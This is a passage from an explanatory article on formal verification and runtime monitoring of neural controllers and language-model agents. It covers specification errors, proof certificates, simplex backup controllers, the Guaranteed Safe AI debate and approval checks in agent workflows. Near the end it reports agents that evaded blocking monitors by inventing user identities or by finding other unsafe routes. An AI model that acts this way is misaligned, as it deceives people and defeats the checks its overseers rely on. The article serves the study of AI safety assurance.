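where → means "implies". A robot that leaves the stove on for a week and then turns it off satisfies the formula. What the household wants is probably a deadline.

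Translating rules into formulas is hard for language models too. Zhan and colleagues gave several of them safety rules in English and compared the resulting LTL formulas with reference versions, using Büchi automata to check whether any path satisfied one formula but not the other. GPT-5.5 produced an equivalent formula in 71.4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 76.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 84.5%. None made syntax errors, so a verifier would have accepted the wrong formulas as valid input. Some of these may have been too strict rather than too lenient, which would cause false alarms but not hide a hazard.

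The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a wider gap for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the descriptions that GPT-4o wrote were valid, but only 24.8% described the intended problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These are older models, but the survey found no study of open-ended tasks with an error rate below 10%.

### Arithmetic

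The theory of MN-MAS uses real numbers, while solvers and deployed networks round them. The cart's first step shows the difference. From 0.4, its own move takes it to 0.2, and a gust of 0.1 takes it to 0.3, so ◯(e₁ ≤ 0.3) is true. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30000000000000004, so the formula fails in simulation. The difference is negligible for a real cart, but a proof with no margin doesn't guarantee that the property holds in the running program.

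Rounding can have larger effects when a network chooses between separate actions. The Cart Pole agent pushes in whichever direction, left or right, has the higher score. If the scores are almost equal, an error in the eighth decimal place can reverse the push. To account for this, the model can allow either action whenever the scores differ by less than the possible rounding error.

The solver rounds too. To guard against errors in a proof, it can supply a certificate that a small program checks with exact fractions. Suppose we want to prove that the first cart can't be at 0.31 or beyond after one step. A violation would have to satisfy three inequalities:

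e′ − 0.5e ≤ 0.1,  e ≤ 0.4,  −e′ ≤ −0.31.

Adding the first inequality, the third, and half of the second cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.01, which is impossible. The multipliers 1, ½ and 1 are the certificate. Anyone can check them by repeating the addition, regardless of how the solver found them. A MILP proof needs one such list of multipliers for every branch where the search stopped.

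In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann proposes the same division of labor on a larger scale. AI systems would do the hard work of finding proofs and certificates, and a small, trusted checker would confirm them. The people responsible could then concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, which no checker can confirm.

### The deployed policy

A proof covers one set of weights. Retraining the network, compressing it to run on a smaller chip or replacing it with a distilled copy creates a different policy. If the proof used an inductive invariant, a one-step check shows whether the old invariant also works for the new weights, so the engineer may not have to start again. In the cart example, the invariant works for any policy that corrects between 20% and 180% of the distance.

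The buyer of a verified machine also has to know that the proof applies to that particular machine. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a machine could contain manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors that the proof doesn't cover. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptography to tie a certificate to a specific system. A digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal any later change to them, but not a faulty transistor. Ammann still lists transferring proofs between organizations as one of the programme's open problems.

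A run-time monitor can check some of the proof's premises while the system operates. For the first cart, the monitor subtracts half the old distance from the new one. If the result is outside −0.1 to 0.1, the wind has exceeded its assumed limit or something else in the model is wrong. A gust of 0.2 would set off the alarm while the carts were still far enough apart, because a cart within 0.4 of its target can take one gust of up to 0.3 and still be within 0.5.

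The response to an alarm needs its own proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, verified backup. The advanced controller keeps control only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. For the carts, the backup can be the rule −0.5e. An unverified network may propose any move a, and the system accepts it if |e + a| ≤ 0.4, since the cart will then be within 0.5 whatever the wind does. Otherwise the backup moves the cart. The required gap holds for every network, including one that someone has retrained or tampered with, as long as this check and the backup work.

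This approach needs a set of states from which the backup can always recover, and such sets are hard to find for larger systems. Marzari and colleagues report that run-time shields of this kind have worked mainly in small, discrete tasks. They also note that when a neural network produces the safe set, that network must be verified instead.

### Proofs, tests and certification

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. The safety case has to estimate how likely those assumptions are to hold. If each of the six premises has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.6%, whether or not the failures are related. The overall claim then holds with a probability of at least 99.4%, and only better evidence for the premises can improve that figure.

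Tests in a simulator depend on most of the same premises as a proof and cover fewer runs. Tests on the real machine don't need a model of the wind or the sensors, but they are slow, since it takes about 300 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A good safety case therefore uses a proof to cover rare combinations of events that nobody would think to test, and real runs to check whether the model's limits on wind and sensor errors are realistic.

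Aviation already has rules for combining proof and testing in conventional software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that lets developers use proofs to meet some objectives they would otherwise meet by testing. The standard also expects developers to trace code back to individual requirements, which is difficult for a trained network because no particular weight corresponds to "keep 500 feet away". A proof about the closed loop could show that the requirement holds without identifying which part of the network is responsible, but a regulator would still have to accept the proof's premises.

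### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of assurance to much more powerful AI. A system would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee could be a proof, a bound on a probability or a bound that becomes reliable with enough computation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, using a conservative over-approximation if feasible, but it doesn't have to model the whole world.

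Dickson argues that such guarantees won't be available soon for the most serious threats. One example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

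The defenders reply that verified software would be valuable even if physical systems still couldn't be verified. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defense research agency DARPA, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This answers the charge that proofs are useless in practice, but not Dickson's main point, because resisting a cyberattack is still a property of software.

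The two sides disagree more directly about biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would be just as unrealistic.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the narrower question of whether any of a virus's proteins would let it through a cell's membrane, which it must cross to infect the cell. One could check this with a model of a tiny patch of membrane rather than a body, and without knowing the exact starting state. Because the test is an over-approximation, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also cover only one route to harm. A guarantee would have to cover every route, including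 one Dickson mentions, in which someone inserts a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that effort on analyzing threats directly. The reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and this one has the advantage of making them explicit, so others can inspect them. For example, anyone who reads the Cart Pole formula can see that it omits one side. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and inspection works best when the model is small enough for people to understand.

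Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a model can cover what really happens and still be narrow enough for a proof. Allowing gusts of 0.3 would cover more weather, but the proof for the carts would no longer hold. Physics and measurements can determine the right limit for carts, but nobody has a comparable theory of conversation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

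The British programme has changed its plans since 2024. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the task because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification and chose cybersecurity as its first focus. Cybersecurity suits the method because a program's code is already a formal object, which leaves much less of the world model open to dispute.

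### Agents built on language models

The largest policy that Hosseini and colleagues verified, for Lunar Lander, has about 3,400 weights. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller language models that Zhan and colleagues tested, has about eight billion, more than two million times as many. Size is only part of the difficulty. Zhan and colleagues point out that nobody has a manageable formal description of what a language-model agent observes, or a usable probability model of what it will do next.

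One approach is to verify the program around a language model while leaving the model's own behavior unspecified. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentVerify, which treats the language model as a non-deterministic component of a finite-state machine. The property must then hold for every answer the model could return.

Suppose an agent drafts a payment, asks a person to approve it and then pays. The rule that it never pays before approval is

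approved R ¬paid,

where ¬ means "not". If the program contains a direct step from drafting to paying, the checker finds a counterexample, even if the language model has never taken that step in any test. If every route to payment passes through approval, the rule holds however badly the language model behaves. The proof doesn't show that the amount is right or that the person read the request.

Such checks are fast and find real faults. According to the survey, the tool AgentProof found that 27% of the 18 workflows it examined had structural defects and that 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The tool checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. But it needs the whole workflow in advance, and many agents decide what to do as they go. The survey also found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds.

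When an agent has no plan in advance, a monitor can check each action just before the agent performs it. Agent-C goes further and restricts the words the language model can generate, so that it can't complete a forbidden action. In the tests the survey describes, this raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100%. It also completed more of its tasks, 70.6% instead of 66.1%, because the agent had to find a permitted alternative instead of being stopped.

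Blocking alone can work much less well. In a study of customer-service agents, monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to get past a check, and others found a different unsafe route. This is partly because a monitor can enforce a safety property, such as "never pay without approval", by refusing an action at a particular step, but refusing actions cannot guarantee a liveness property, such as the agent eventually finishing its task.

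Simulation can reveal dangers that a written plan doesn't show, such as a robot putting a phone down on a stove or near water. Zhan and colleagues run an agent several times, merge the runs into a tree and check CTL formulas on it. "On all paths" means only the sampled paths, so the method can find violations but can't prove there are none. In their full set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 51.7% successfully and safely, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41.2%.

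The evidence for all these methods is still thin. The survey gives seven of the nine main claims it grades the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas. The result about blocked actions, for example, comes from a single study, and agents with different tasks or newer language models might do better.
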